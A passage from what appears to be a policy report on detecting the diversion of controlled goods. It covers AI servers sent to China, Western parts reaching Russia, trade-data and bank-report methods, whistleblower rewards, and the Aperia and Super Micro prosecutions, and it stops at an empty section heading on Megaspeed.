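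US customs officers replaced the goods with sand in a case against Charles McVey, a California businessman. They removed controlled equipment from a container when its flight from Mexico City towards Amsterdam stopped in Houston. The sand reportedly went on to a space institute in Moscow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Businessman Fined for Smuggling High-Tech Systems*. The Commerce Department later imposed $1.24 million in fines. But McVey had fled the country after posting a $1 million bond, and agents said in court records that he had shredded documents before they could seize them. In Karni's case, the simultaneous searches in New Jersey and Cape Town reduced the risk of losing evidence this way.

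Both methods need a lead to begin. Controlled delivery usually needs help from the manufacturer or carrier, and from police in every country where officers want to make a search or arrest. It is also harder with expensive goods. A smuggler may test an AI server in the hub before paying for it, so a disabled one could expose the operation. But if agents send a working server instead and lose track of it, they will have helped to deliver it.

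### Trackers in AI server shipments

In August 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said it applied only to selected shipments under investigation. Others in the supply chain described trackers in shipments of servers from the American manufacturers Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. Dell said it was not aware of such a government initiative. Reuters could not establish when agents had begun using the trackers or how often they used them.

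The trackers were usually in the packaging. A 2024 shipment described to Reuters had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. The technique dates back to at least 1985, when, according to Reuters, customs officers acting on a court order fitted a tracker to a shipment of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

A tracker can show that a crate declared for Kuala Lumpur has arrived in Shenzhen, and the positions in between may reveal the warehouse where it changed hands. That gives investigators a dated record and places to search. But if the tracker is in the packaging, and a trader unpacks the servers in Malaysia and sends them on in new crates, the tracker stays in Malaysia and appears to confirm an honest delivery. A tracker that stops reporting may have been removed, may have a dead battery, or may be blocked by the servers' metal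 casing.

Smugglers know about the trackers. One person told Reuters they had seen images of resellers removing them, and court papers in one AI chip prosecution quote a suspect telling another to look for them. The trackers may still deter diversion, because a smuggler who cannot tell which consignments contain one has to search them all or accept a greater risk of being caught. Using only a few trackers takes modest resources, but putting one in every AI server would require agents to gain access to each shipment and investigate thousands of signals, most of them from honest customers.

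### Paying for tips

Karni's informant was anonymous, and nothing in the court record suggests a reward. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a programme at BIS to pay people for such information. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on dual-use exports. The sponsors presented the bill as a measure against chip smuggling to China, but it would cover export-control violations in general.

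According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version of the bill, an informant whose original information led to a collected fine of more than $1 million would receive between 10 and 30 per cent of it. People who are not US citizens would be eligible, which is important because the people who know what happened to a server are often in the hub. Violators' penalties would finance the programme through a dedicated fund. The bill would also require a public portal for tips and an expedited review process, and would let informants sue employers who retaliate against them.

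The Senate version has made the most progress. CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) records that the Senate passed it with changes on 20 May 2026, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) says the vote was unanimous. A House committee sent a companion bill to the full House on 22 April. The Senate bill was pending in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). The publisher is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the bill.

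Under the bill, an employee who exposed the shipments behind the Applied Materials settlement of about $252 million could have received between $25 million and $76 million, if the whole amount had counted as a collected fine. An employee who exposed a front company with no assets might receive nothing, because BIS could not collect the fine. The bill therefore offers larger rewards to people inside manufacturers, large distributors and data-centre companies than to people who know about the small firms that smugglers set up and abandon.

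The drafters modelled the BIS programme on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. According to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, the SEC programme has helped to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. IAPS expects the BIS version to pay for itself. The $6 billion figure does not show how many of the cases the SEC would have found without tips, or whether fraud declined. Also, many of the SEC's targets are companies with assets in the United States, where it can collect penalties.

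Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales provide better evidence that rewards encourage informants to come forward in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where a federal law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, employees brought 41 per cent of the cases to light, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap is large, but rewards may not explain all of it, because health care may differ in other ways.

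More tips would also mean more work for BIS, which would need staff to separate useful reports from mistakes and from accusations by competitors. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Although the bill would pay informants abroad, it might not protect them as well. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the similar protection in securities law did not cover a Taiwanese man whom Siemens had employed in China. A clerk in a Malaysian warehouse might be similarly unprotected, and could also risk prosecution under local secrecy laws or violence from the smugglers.

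### What the known cases leave out

The informant in the Karni case gave investigators the trader's name, the product and the destination. With that, they could disable the goods and obtain evidence that led to a guilty plea. A statistical anomaly in trade data could not have provided these details. Intelligence can be just as specific, but it can be hard to use in court because an agency may refuse to identify its source. Intelligence was enough to stop the *BBC China*, but the prosecutions that followed were slow and incomplete.

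Governments can encourage tips by offering rewards and recruiting informants, but they can't produce them on demand, because a tip depends on someone knowing about a scheme and having a reason to talk. Large schemes involve more employees and suppliers who might talk than small schemes run by relatives or by a state's own intelligence service.

This makes large schemes look more common than they are. Suppose there are 100 large diversion schemes and 900 small ones, and informants expose 10 per cent of the large schemes but only 1 per cent of the small. The authorities would know of ten large schemes and nine small ones, so large schemes would make up more than half of the known cases but only a tenth of the total. An analyst who treated the court files as a representative sample would badly misjudge how diverters usually work.

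The files also make informants look more important to detection overall than they are. Prosecutors bring charges when they have evidence of what a defendant knew, and informants and undercover agents are good at supplying it. When a customs officer turns back a suspicious crate or a distributor refuses a doubtful order, there may be no prosecution and no public record.

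## Trade records, bank reports and recovered parts

Even when no insider reports a diversion, it leaves customs and payment records, and soldiers may find the parts in captured weapons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, researchers and officials have searched this evidence for Western electronics that reached Russian arms factories. The goods of most concern are on the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom share. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), the list grew from 38 types of goods in July 2023 to 50 by February 2024. Integrated circuits make up the top tier, and the lower tiers include navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

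### Comparing two countries' trade records

A correctly declared shipment appears in the customs records of both the exporting and the importing country, and mirror statistics compare the two. If Germany reports exporting $10 million of bearings to Armenia, but Armenia reports importing only $4 million from Germany, some of the missing $6 million may have gone straight to Russia under false papers. The figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Goods sent in December may arrive in January, the two customs services may classify the same part differently, and import figures normally include freight and insurance, which export figures leave out.

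Nobody can make this comparison for Russia itself, because it stopped publishing detailed trade data after the invasion. Researchers use its partners' export figures instead. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, does this for all Russian trade in its *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), which it still updates. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, does it for the high-priority goods.

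The substitute data are incomplete. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the KSE Institute's first quarterly report of the year, say the countries that publish data account for 97 to 98 per cent of Russia's total imports, but that share is for goods of every kind. The UAE publishes no product-level figures, and an earlier KSE investigation found that it supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, so the data probably cover less of the controlled trade than of trade in general. Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Governments under Western pressure also have a reason to conceal sales to Russia. When Risinger and colleagues compared the official statistics with Russian transaction records, which were available through unofficial channels until 2023, they found meaningful under-reporting, and their preliminary analysis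 pointed to China and Hong Kong as important sources of it.

### Measuring an import surge

A second use of trade data is to look for a hub whose imports of controlled goods jump soon after a control takes effect. In its simplest form the calculation is

excess trade = trade now − (trade before the control × expected growth)

where expected growth is the factor by which honest trade would have grown anyway. For Kyrgyzstan, the campaign group Freedom for Eurasia cites EU data showing that EU exports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2025 were nearly 800 per cent above their level before the invasion. If the earlier level is 100, the later one is about 900. With no growth in honest demand, the excess is 800, or 89 per cent of the trade. If honest demand had doubled, the excess would be 900 − 200 = 700, or 78 per cent.

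Expected growth is therefore the figure most open to argument. One way to estimate it is to look at similar trade that the controls did not affect. The technique called difference-in-differences does this by subtracting the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, applied it to monthly exports of machinery and electronics to estimate how far Russia's purchases had shifted to countries outside the sanctions.

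The starting date also affects the result. Russia seems to have stockpiled before the invasion. Its imports of top-tier circuits from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December. Using December as the baseline would put normal trade at three times its usual level. The ifo Institute's *Russia Circumventing Sanctions via CIS Countries and Turkey* (2024) used 2019 instead, and concluded that sanctions evasion through Turkey, Armenia and three Central Asian countries was very probable.

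Even a well-measured surge shows that a hub bought more than expected, but not where the goods went. The case against Kyrgyzstan is stronger because its exports of high-priority goods to Russia also rose, by about 1,200 per cent. But the two percentages cannot show that Kyrgyzstan sold Russia the same goods it bought from the EU. If its purchases from the EU had risen from $1 million to $9 million, and its sales to Russia from $5 million to $65 million, most of what it sold would have had to come from elsewhere.

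High percentage growth can also come from a small amount of trade. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) found dramatic growth in exports from Central Asia and the Caucasus, but those countries still had only a moderate share of Russia's imports. The KSE Institute's second report, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), finds little evidence that Western countries rerouted their former Russian sales through Russia's customs-union partners on a large scale. Network equipment is the main exception among wireless and communications goods. Sweden, the United States and Latvia account for most of the increase in that category. Exports from the Netherlands, Russia's main supplier before the war, did not follow the same pattern, as they would have if Dutch sellers had rerouted their sales through those partners.

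### The EU's first use of its anti-circumvention tool

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a whole country if that country was a persistent route to Russia. It first used this power in April 2026, when it banned exports to Kyrgyzstan of metalworking machining centres and a category of communications equipment that includes network switches and routers, according to Interfax's *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time* (2026). The law firm Kinstellar notes that the EU based the decision on an assessment of trade data, which it could repeat for other countries.

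A country-wide ban does not require proof against any one trader, so traders cannot escape it by setting up a new front company. But it also blocks honest Kyrgyz buyers, and it does not cover other goods. Freedom for Eurasia welcomed the ban but said that the two categories were not the only high-priority EU exports of concern. Traders can also move to Kazakhstan, which belongs to the same customs union. The EU has continued to list individual companies as well. In July 2026 the European Commission announced 51 additions, of which 27 were outside Russia, including 14 in China, four in Turkey and three in Kyrgyzstan.

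### How far Russia's supply fell

Risinger and Hilgenstock find that the value of Russia's high-priority imports fell by more than half for an extended period, although its arms industry needed more of these goods than before. Direct sales from the countries that imposed controls almost disappeared. China's share rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to about 75 per cent.

The effect varied by product. China almost completely replaced Western suppliers of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, and accounted for 95 per cent of reported converter exports to Russia in 2025. Hong Kong took over the supply of processors and some other integrated circuits. It re-exports circuits on a large scale, so these may still be Western chips sent by a longer route. But its monthly sales of top-tier goods hardly matched what Dutch suppliers alone had once sent. Russia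 increased its imports in only one tier, machine tools and their components.

The Western share of the Chinese total is unknown because public trade data cannot separate goods made by Chinese companies from Western goods transshipped through China, according to slides published by the KSE Institute (2026). A fall in reported trade also does not measure a fall in the supply of Western parts, because traders can hide a sale by giving it a different product code. Still, the reported decline is large, and direct Western sales fell so steeply in the spring of 2022 that under-reporting is unlikely to explain the drop.

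### What Russia pays

If a control works even partly, buyers should have to pay more. Risinger and Hilgenstock measure this with a premium:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

In 2025, Russia paid on average roughly 300 per cent more than China's other customers for Chinese high-priority goods, the equivalent of paying $40 for a part that costs others $10. When Risinger and Hilgenstock compared what Russia paid all its suppliers with the world market price, the premium was below 50 per cent for most of the war. Both results can be true because the comparison prices differ, and because Russia paid suppliers outside China little more than the market price, or even less, for some of the largest categories.

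Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on method. Some customs records count items and others count kilograms, and errors in either produce absurd prices. To limit the effect of these errors, Risinger and Hilgenstock cap the highest tenth of prices. A single customs code can also cover a cheap component and an expensive one. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions or smaller quantities.

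The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT, compared price changes instead. It found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, against 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Prices for Russian buyers therefore rose by about 72 per cent relative to those for other customers (1.87 ÷ 1.09). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76 per cent while the volume fell by 13 per cent. The average price thus doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87), so dollar values alone would have given the false impression that supply was growing. The BOFIT study also found that Turkish exporters had raised prices to Russian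 buyers by 25 to 55 per cent compared with other goods.

Higher import prices may not reflect the cost of rerouting goods around sanctions. *Working Around Sanctions* (2025), a brief from the French research centre CEPII, attributed the overall rise in Russia's import prices mainly to exporters taking larger margins and found that circumvention did not explain it. A seller in China can charge more because the Russian buyer has few alternatives, even if the goods are Chinese and travel directly. Whatever the cause, higher prices leave Russia with less to spend. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) concludes that sanctions have raised Russia's costs and could be tightened, but are not enough without continued support for Ukraine.

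### From one hub to the next

A route can open and close within months, as India's trade with Russia shows. In 2023 India sent Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of goods in the tier that includes discrete electronic components and digital cameras. Risinger and colleagues report that the monthly figure reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, second only to China, before falling to $7 million in September.

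They link the collapse to American pressure on banks. Secondary sanctions penalise foreign companies for dealing with a sanctioned party, and in December 2023 the United States authorised them against banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. In July 2024 the deputy Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to India's banking association to warn of this risk. The timing fits, although trade peaked the month after the letter, and India may have had its own reasons to rebalance its trade with Russia. If the December 2023 authorisation had made Chinese sellers more cautious, the premium Russia paid China would be expected to rise, but it did not rise immediately.

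Malaysia's exports of bearings and other mechanical parts to Russia followed a similar course, peaking at $20 million in August 2024 and falling below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's high-priority exports to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which Risinger and colleagues had Thai data. Some of the Malaysian trade may have moved to Thailand, but the totals alone can't show whether it did. If a diversion route moves from a country that publishes its trade figures to one that doesn't, the diversion will appear in the data to have ended even though it continues.

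### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Company accounts can mislead even more than customs data. In the three months to 27 October 2024, Nvidia reported revenue of $35.1 billion, of which $7.7 billion, or 22 per cent, was billed to customers in Singapore. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for that quarter states that most of the shipments behind the Singapore revenue went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant". But many readers took the revenue figure as evidence of an enormous flow of AI chips into Singapore, and from there perhaps to China.

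The *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, put physical deliveries to Singapore at less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Fortune (2025) ties that share to the same quarter. One per cent of that quarter's $35.1 billion revenue is $351 million, so Nvidia billed more than $20 to Singapore for every dollar of goods that arrived there. The minister explained that global companies commonly centralise their billing in a hub.

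The surge formula would have magnified the error. A year earlier, Nvidia had billed $2.7 billion to Singapore, and its total revenue had since grown by a factor of 1.94. If Singapore's share had stayed the same, the new figure would have been about $5.2 billion. The actual figure was about $2.5 billion higher. That difference looks like excess trade, but it is several times the value of everything that physically arrived.

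Nvidia has since switched from classifying revenue by billing address to classifying it by the location of the customer's headquarters. It billed $23.7 billion of its revenue for the year to January 2025 to addresses in Singapore and $17.1 billion to addresses in China, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-visualisation site. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the following year, which uses the new method, attributes $25.0 billion of the same sales to China, including Hong Kong. Singapore is not listed separately, and all the unlisted countries together account for $4.4 billion. At least $7.9 billion of sales to Chinese-headquartered customers must therefore have been billed outside China. That is not evidence of diversion either, since the total includes products that Nvidia could lawfully sell to Chinese companies and, according to the filing, goods may go to places other than the customer's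 headquarters.

The delivery figures also don't rule out diversion through Singapore, because they cover products that Nvidia sold and may not include servers that another company built elsewhere with Nvidia chips and then shipped to Singapore. To detect diversion, an investigator has to compare what a particular buyer received with what it still has, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that reportedly imported more chips than were installed.

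### What banks report

Payment records identify the buyer, unlike customs totals. American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days of detecting them, and must not tell the customer. Dollar payments between two foreign companies often pass through a bank in the United States, so that bank may have a record of the sale. Traders can avoid this by paying in yuan or dirhams.

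FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert on evasion of the Russia controls in June 2022. They listed goods of concern and warning signs, and asked banks to include a set phrase in their reports so that analysts could find those reports by searching for it. In a second alert, in May 2023, they added customs codes for the most sensitive electronics. They asked banks to look for companies in countries outside the coalition that were founded after the invasion and traded in goods under those codes, and for customers who had bought no such goods before the invasion. In November 2023 they introduced another search phrase for evasion of export controls elsewhere in the world.

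In September 2023 FinCEN published an analysis of 333 of these reports, which described nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Many involved electronics companies and intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE. American financial institutions file several million suspicious activity reports a year on all subjects, so these 333 would have been hard to find without the search phrases. The total is the value of payments that banks considered suspicious, not of goods that reached Russia. Some payments may have been innocent, and two banks may have reported the same one.

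Banks have less information than the alerts imply. They may examine the invoice and the bill of lading if the buyer asks them to guarantee payment, but usually not for a simple transfer, and most never receive the export declarations, which show the customs codes. A bank can therefore identify an unusual customer more easily than an unusual product. It can also be liable if it finances goods knowing that their sale breaks the export controls. *Export Enforcement*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's review of its work in 2024, mentions guidance for banks on this rule.

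### Listing the address instead of the company

Names and addresses from payments, shipping records and company registers can show that apparently unrelated buyers share an office. In 2024 BIS acted on such links by adding addresses to the Entity List for the first time. It listed 16 in Hong Kong and Turkey, where hundreds of shell companies had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia. An exporter now needs a licence to send any item covered by the regulations to a listed address, whichever company uses it.

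Many of these addresses belong to company secretaries, Hong Kong firms that register companies for clients, file their annual returns and often lend them an address. According to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*, the analytics firm Kharon counted more than 1,400 entities at the 16 addresses, an average of almost 90 each. A trader can replace a banned shell company cheaply, but finding a new provider with an unrestricted address is harder. The measure also affects lawful companies that use the same provider.

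In October 2025 BIS extended the policy to Iran by listing three more Hong Kong addresses, bringing the total to 18 in Hong Kong and one in Turkey. All three had ties to Emily Liu, a Chinese national whom the US Treasury sanctioned in 2017 for obtaining Western electronics for an Iranian maker of radar and missile-guidance equipment. An indictment unsealed in 2024 accused her and three others of diverting thousands of American dual-use items to Iran since 2007.

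Two of the addresses were neighbouring rooms on the sixteenth floor of the Ho King Commercial Center, an office block in Kowloon. Company secretaries there had served Liu's network since 2014. After the Treasury sanctioned two of the network's companies in 2017, their owners dissolved them, but the network kept using the same secretarial business and registered a new supplier there that year and another in 2024. A check of the address could have revealed the connection eight years before BIS listed the rooms, even though a check of company names would have missed it.

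The secretary in Room 1605 had moved to another building in January 2025, nine months before the listing. A second firm on the same floor, whose office BIS had listed in June 2024 over goods sent to Russia, moved about a month later. The Wisconsin Project suggests that BIS list the new addresses as the firms move, and argues that this would still catch more companies each time than listing shell companies one by one. It also reports, as a sign of compliance, that the first firm resigned as secretary to two companies about a month after the Treasury sanctioned them.

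### Tracing a part back to its buyer

Parts recovered from weapons show what reached the end user, which trade data cannot. Investigators take the weapon apart and photograph the markings on each component. A chip usually carries the maker's logo, a part number and a code for the production date or batch. Investigators ask the maker which distributor received that batch, then ask the distributor who bought it, and continue until someone has no records or refuses to answer. Because a batch may have gone to dozens of buyers, larger products with individual serial numbers are much easier to trace.

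American radio modules found in Iraq gave investigators an unusually complete trail. According to US prosecutors, a network bought 6,000 of them from a company in Minnesota in 2007 and 2008, saying they were for a telecommunications project in Singapore. The modules went through Singapore to Iran. Between 2008 and 2010, coalition forces in Iraq found at least 16 in unexploded roadside bombs, where they were part of the remote detonation system. The manufacturer's sales records led to the Singapore buyers, and the United States announced charges against an Iranian and four Singaporeans in October 2011.

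Singapore's courts refused to extradite one of the four, Lim Yong Nam. Indonesian police arrested him in 2014, and Indonesia extradited him to the United States in 2016. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 40 months in 2017, nearly a decade after the last shipment. The 16 recovered modules were less than 0.3 per cent of the consignment. Investigators could establish the route from them, but not what had happened to the other 5,984, and the modules were recovered too late to stop any of the shipments.

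The war in Ukraine has produced far more material. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of export controls enforcement* (2024) summarises a KSE study of almost 2,800 foreign components from Russian equipment destroyed or captured in battle. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, focused on AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments because investigators had repeatedly found their chips in Russian weapons. The subcommittee asked the companies for data on their exports to Russia and ten other countries, and used it to connect the parts with surges in trade through several hubs.

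A manufacturer's logo on a recovered chip does not prove that the manufacturer broke the law. The chip may have left the factory years before the controls, passed through several resellers or come out of a household appliance. It may also be a counterfeit. The date code helps to show whether a chip predates the controls, since one made in 2023 cannot have come from a 2021 stockpile. Recovered parts are also a poor guide to quantities, because investigators can examine only the weapons they can reach, and a missile that destroys its target leaves less to examine. Investigators could therefore keep finding Western chips even after a large fall in imports. At $10 each, $1 million still buys 100,000 chips, enough for a great many drones.

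### From a trace to a case

Officials still have to notice these traces and act on them. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general published an audit of how BIS had looked for violations of the Russia and Belarus controls in the 2022 and 2023 financial years. BIS specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand and copied the results into spreadsheets. Their software could not merge data from different sources or pick out shipments that matched known warning signs. The specialists also searched different periods, with one checking the past 12 months of transactions and another going back as far as five years. In 2020 the inspector general had already criticised BIS for lacking a consistent method, and BIS had responded with guides that mainly explained how to enter data.

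During the audit period, BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus and closed seven. The low number of closures is weaker evidence of failure than it appears, because a case normally takes four or five years, and the auditors decided that seven were too few to judge how BIS handled prosecutions. The delays in routine follow-up are harder to excuse. Officials had been unable to verify foreign buyers in 94 end-use checks. BIS was supposed to put such buyers on an internal watch list within days, but in 23 instances it took more than a year, and in 15 it had not done so. One company had given an address in Hong Kong but had no premises there. An officer recommended it for the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed the delays on a heavy workload and the missed nomination on staff turnover.

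BIS's 2024 review describes a new system that automatically checks the foreign parties on every licence application against intelligence records, which staff previously did by hand. The internal watch list also flags people who apply for licences. A front company that orders goods needing no licence for Hong Kong or Dubai never files an application, so neither check would catch it.

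## AI servers sent through Singapore and Malaysia

Three large cases date from the years when buyers in Singapore and Malaysia could usually order AI servers without a licence. Singapore has charged the managers of a local group, Aperia, with lying to server makers about who would use the machines. US prosecutors say three people sent servers made by Super Micro to China through an unnamed Southeast Asian company. Singapore and the US are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported far more Nvidia hardware than outside observers could find at its sites.

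As of early December 2026, none of the three cases had led to a conviction at trial, though one defendant in the Super Micro case had pleaded guilty.

| Case | Amount | Earliest date | First known lead | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia | 917 servers in one group of charges | November 2023 | Anonymous tip | Charges pending against five people and six companies |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million allegedly went to China | October 2023 | Not disclosed | One guilty plea; one trial due in March 2027; one defendant last reported a fugitive |
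| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion imported | 2022 | US monitoring of possible chip diversion | Under investigation and on the Entity List; no charges announced |

The earliest date is the start of the alleged offences for Aperia and Super Micro, and of the recorded imports for Megaspeed.

### The Aperia case

Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the tip had not come from any government (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Police carried out raids on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, writes that the case came to light after a US inquiry into how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had obtained its chips. Shanmugam had said that the case was unrelated to the US inquiry and that the US government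 had made no request.

Dell and Super Micro supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and the servers then went to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the authorities believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. He had asked the United States and Malaysia for help because Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". Malaysia's trade ministry soon said it saw no breach of the country's export-control act, although officials were still considering other laws, according to The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025). Singapore's charges do not connect the servers with China, although many reports do.

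Three senior Aperia managers are accused of falsely telling the sellers (Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus) between November 2023 and February 2025 that one of the group's companies would be the end user. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) names them as Alan Wei, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, who are respectively chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Each faces eight charges of fraud by false representation, and three Aperia companies face eight between them.

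A fourth company, Luxuriate Your Life, faces two charges over statements to Super Micro in November 2023. Its controller, Li Ming, allegedly said that he was an employee and that the company would hold the servers and lease them to others. The leasing claim would have been useful to a diverter, because a leasing company can justify a large order without having computing work of its own, and a seller would expect other firms to use the machines.

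In March 2025 Shanmugam said that customs-related declarations about the servers' destination might have deceived Singapore's own agencies. The fraud charges of July 2026 instead concern statements to the suppliers, which should be easier to prove. Prosecutors need to show that the buyers lied about the end user, and emails and sales records may contain evidence of this. They do not need to show where the servers went after Malaysia. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

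The only published count of servers comes from the November 2026 charges against Shi Bingzhe, who was the director of Superphi and the chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police say the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Shi faces 41 charges, apparently one for each transaction. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud.

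If Aperia International did resell the servers, it was not their end user, and its alleged statement to the suppliers would have been false even if every server had stayed in Singapore. Police have not said how many chips the 917 servers contained. With eight each, a common configuration, the total would be 7,336.

Police also allege that Wei put about S$38 million (roughly US$30 million) of criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million. They have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei therefore has far more to lose than a front company with no assets would. The raids came 15 months after the first alleged false statement. The alleged false statements continued until the month of the raids, so apparently no supplier had cut off the group over the earlier ones.

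### Super Micro and "Company-1"

In the Aperia case, the buyers allegedly deceived the manufacturers. US prosecutors say that in the Super Micro case, people on the manufacturer's side helped the buyer deceive the company. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, which was unsealed on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a Super Micro co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

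Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Nobody involved had a US licence to export them there.

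Super Micro had compliance staff whose job was to question such orders. According to the indictment, quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants exchanged draft answers with false information about Company-1's business and pressed compliance staff to approve shipments. They also allegedly set up dummy servers for inspectors to count.

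According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department gives a figure for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. It has not said how much of the other $2 billion reached Chinese buyers, though an FBI official said the defendants conspired to sell them "billions of dollars' worth" of servers. Press reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the size of the scheme. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, for example, reported for Reuters that the three were charged with helping to smuggle at least that much technology to China.

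The shipments may have accelerated because of a deadline. In January 2025, after the US government announced restrictions due to begin in May, Liaw allegedly wrote to an executive at Company-1: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Days later he offered to ship 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips by February. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes these messages from the indictment. The dates fit those of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was later abandoned.

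The messages could also help prosecutors prove that Liaw knew the trade was unlawful. In March 2025 the same executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and added "I'm very concerned Wally". Liaw allegedly tried to reassure the executive and kept asking about orders. A jury has not yet heard Liaw's explanation of these exchanges.

The Justice Department has not disclosed what first led investigators to the scheme, but Reuters reported in 2024 that China had acquired banned Nvidia chips in servers from Super Micro and other makers. By then Company-1 had become Super Micro's eleventh-ranked customer. Super Micro's compliance team began an audit late that year, before the alleged shipments of April and May 2025. Prosecutors date the start of the scheme to about October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme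 to divert AI servers* (2026), so it had run for up to 29 months before the first arrests.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea does not prove the case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant to his defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when the department announced the charges.

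Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies. It put Liaw and Chang on leave in March and ended its contract with Sun. In August it announced that an independent investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though Fortune (2026) noted that the company gave few details. Its shares had fallen by about a third the day after the indictment became public, and investors sued within a week.

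The company had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. It had sent servers and components through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. According to Gerut, it paid three penalties totalling about $455,000, and the sentencing memorandum called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes". None of the founders faced charges.

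### Megaspeed's missing chips

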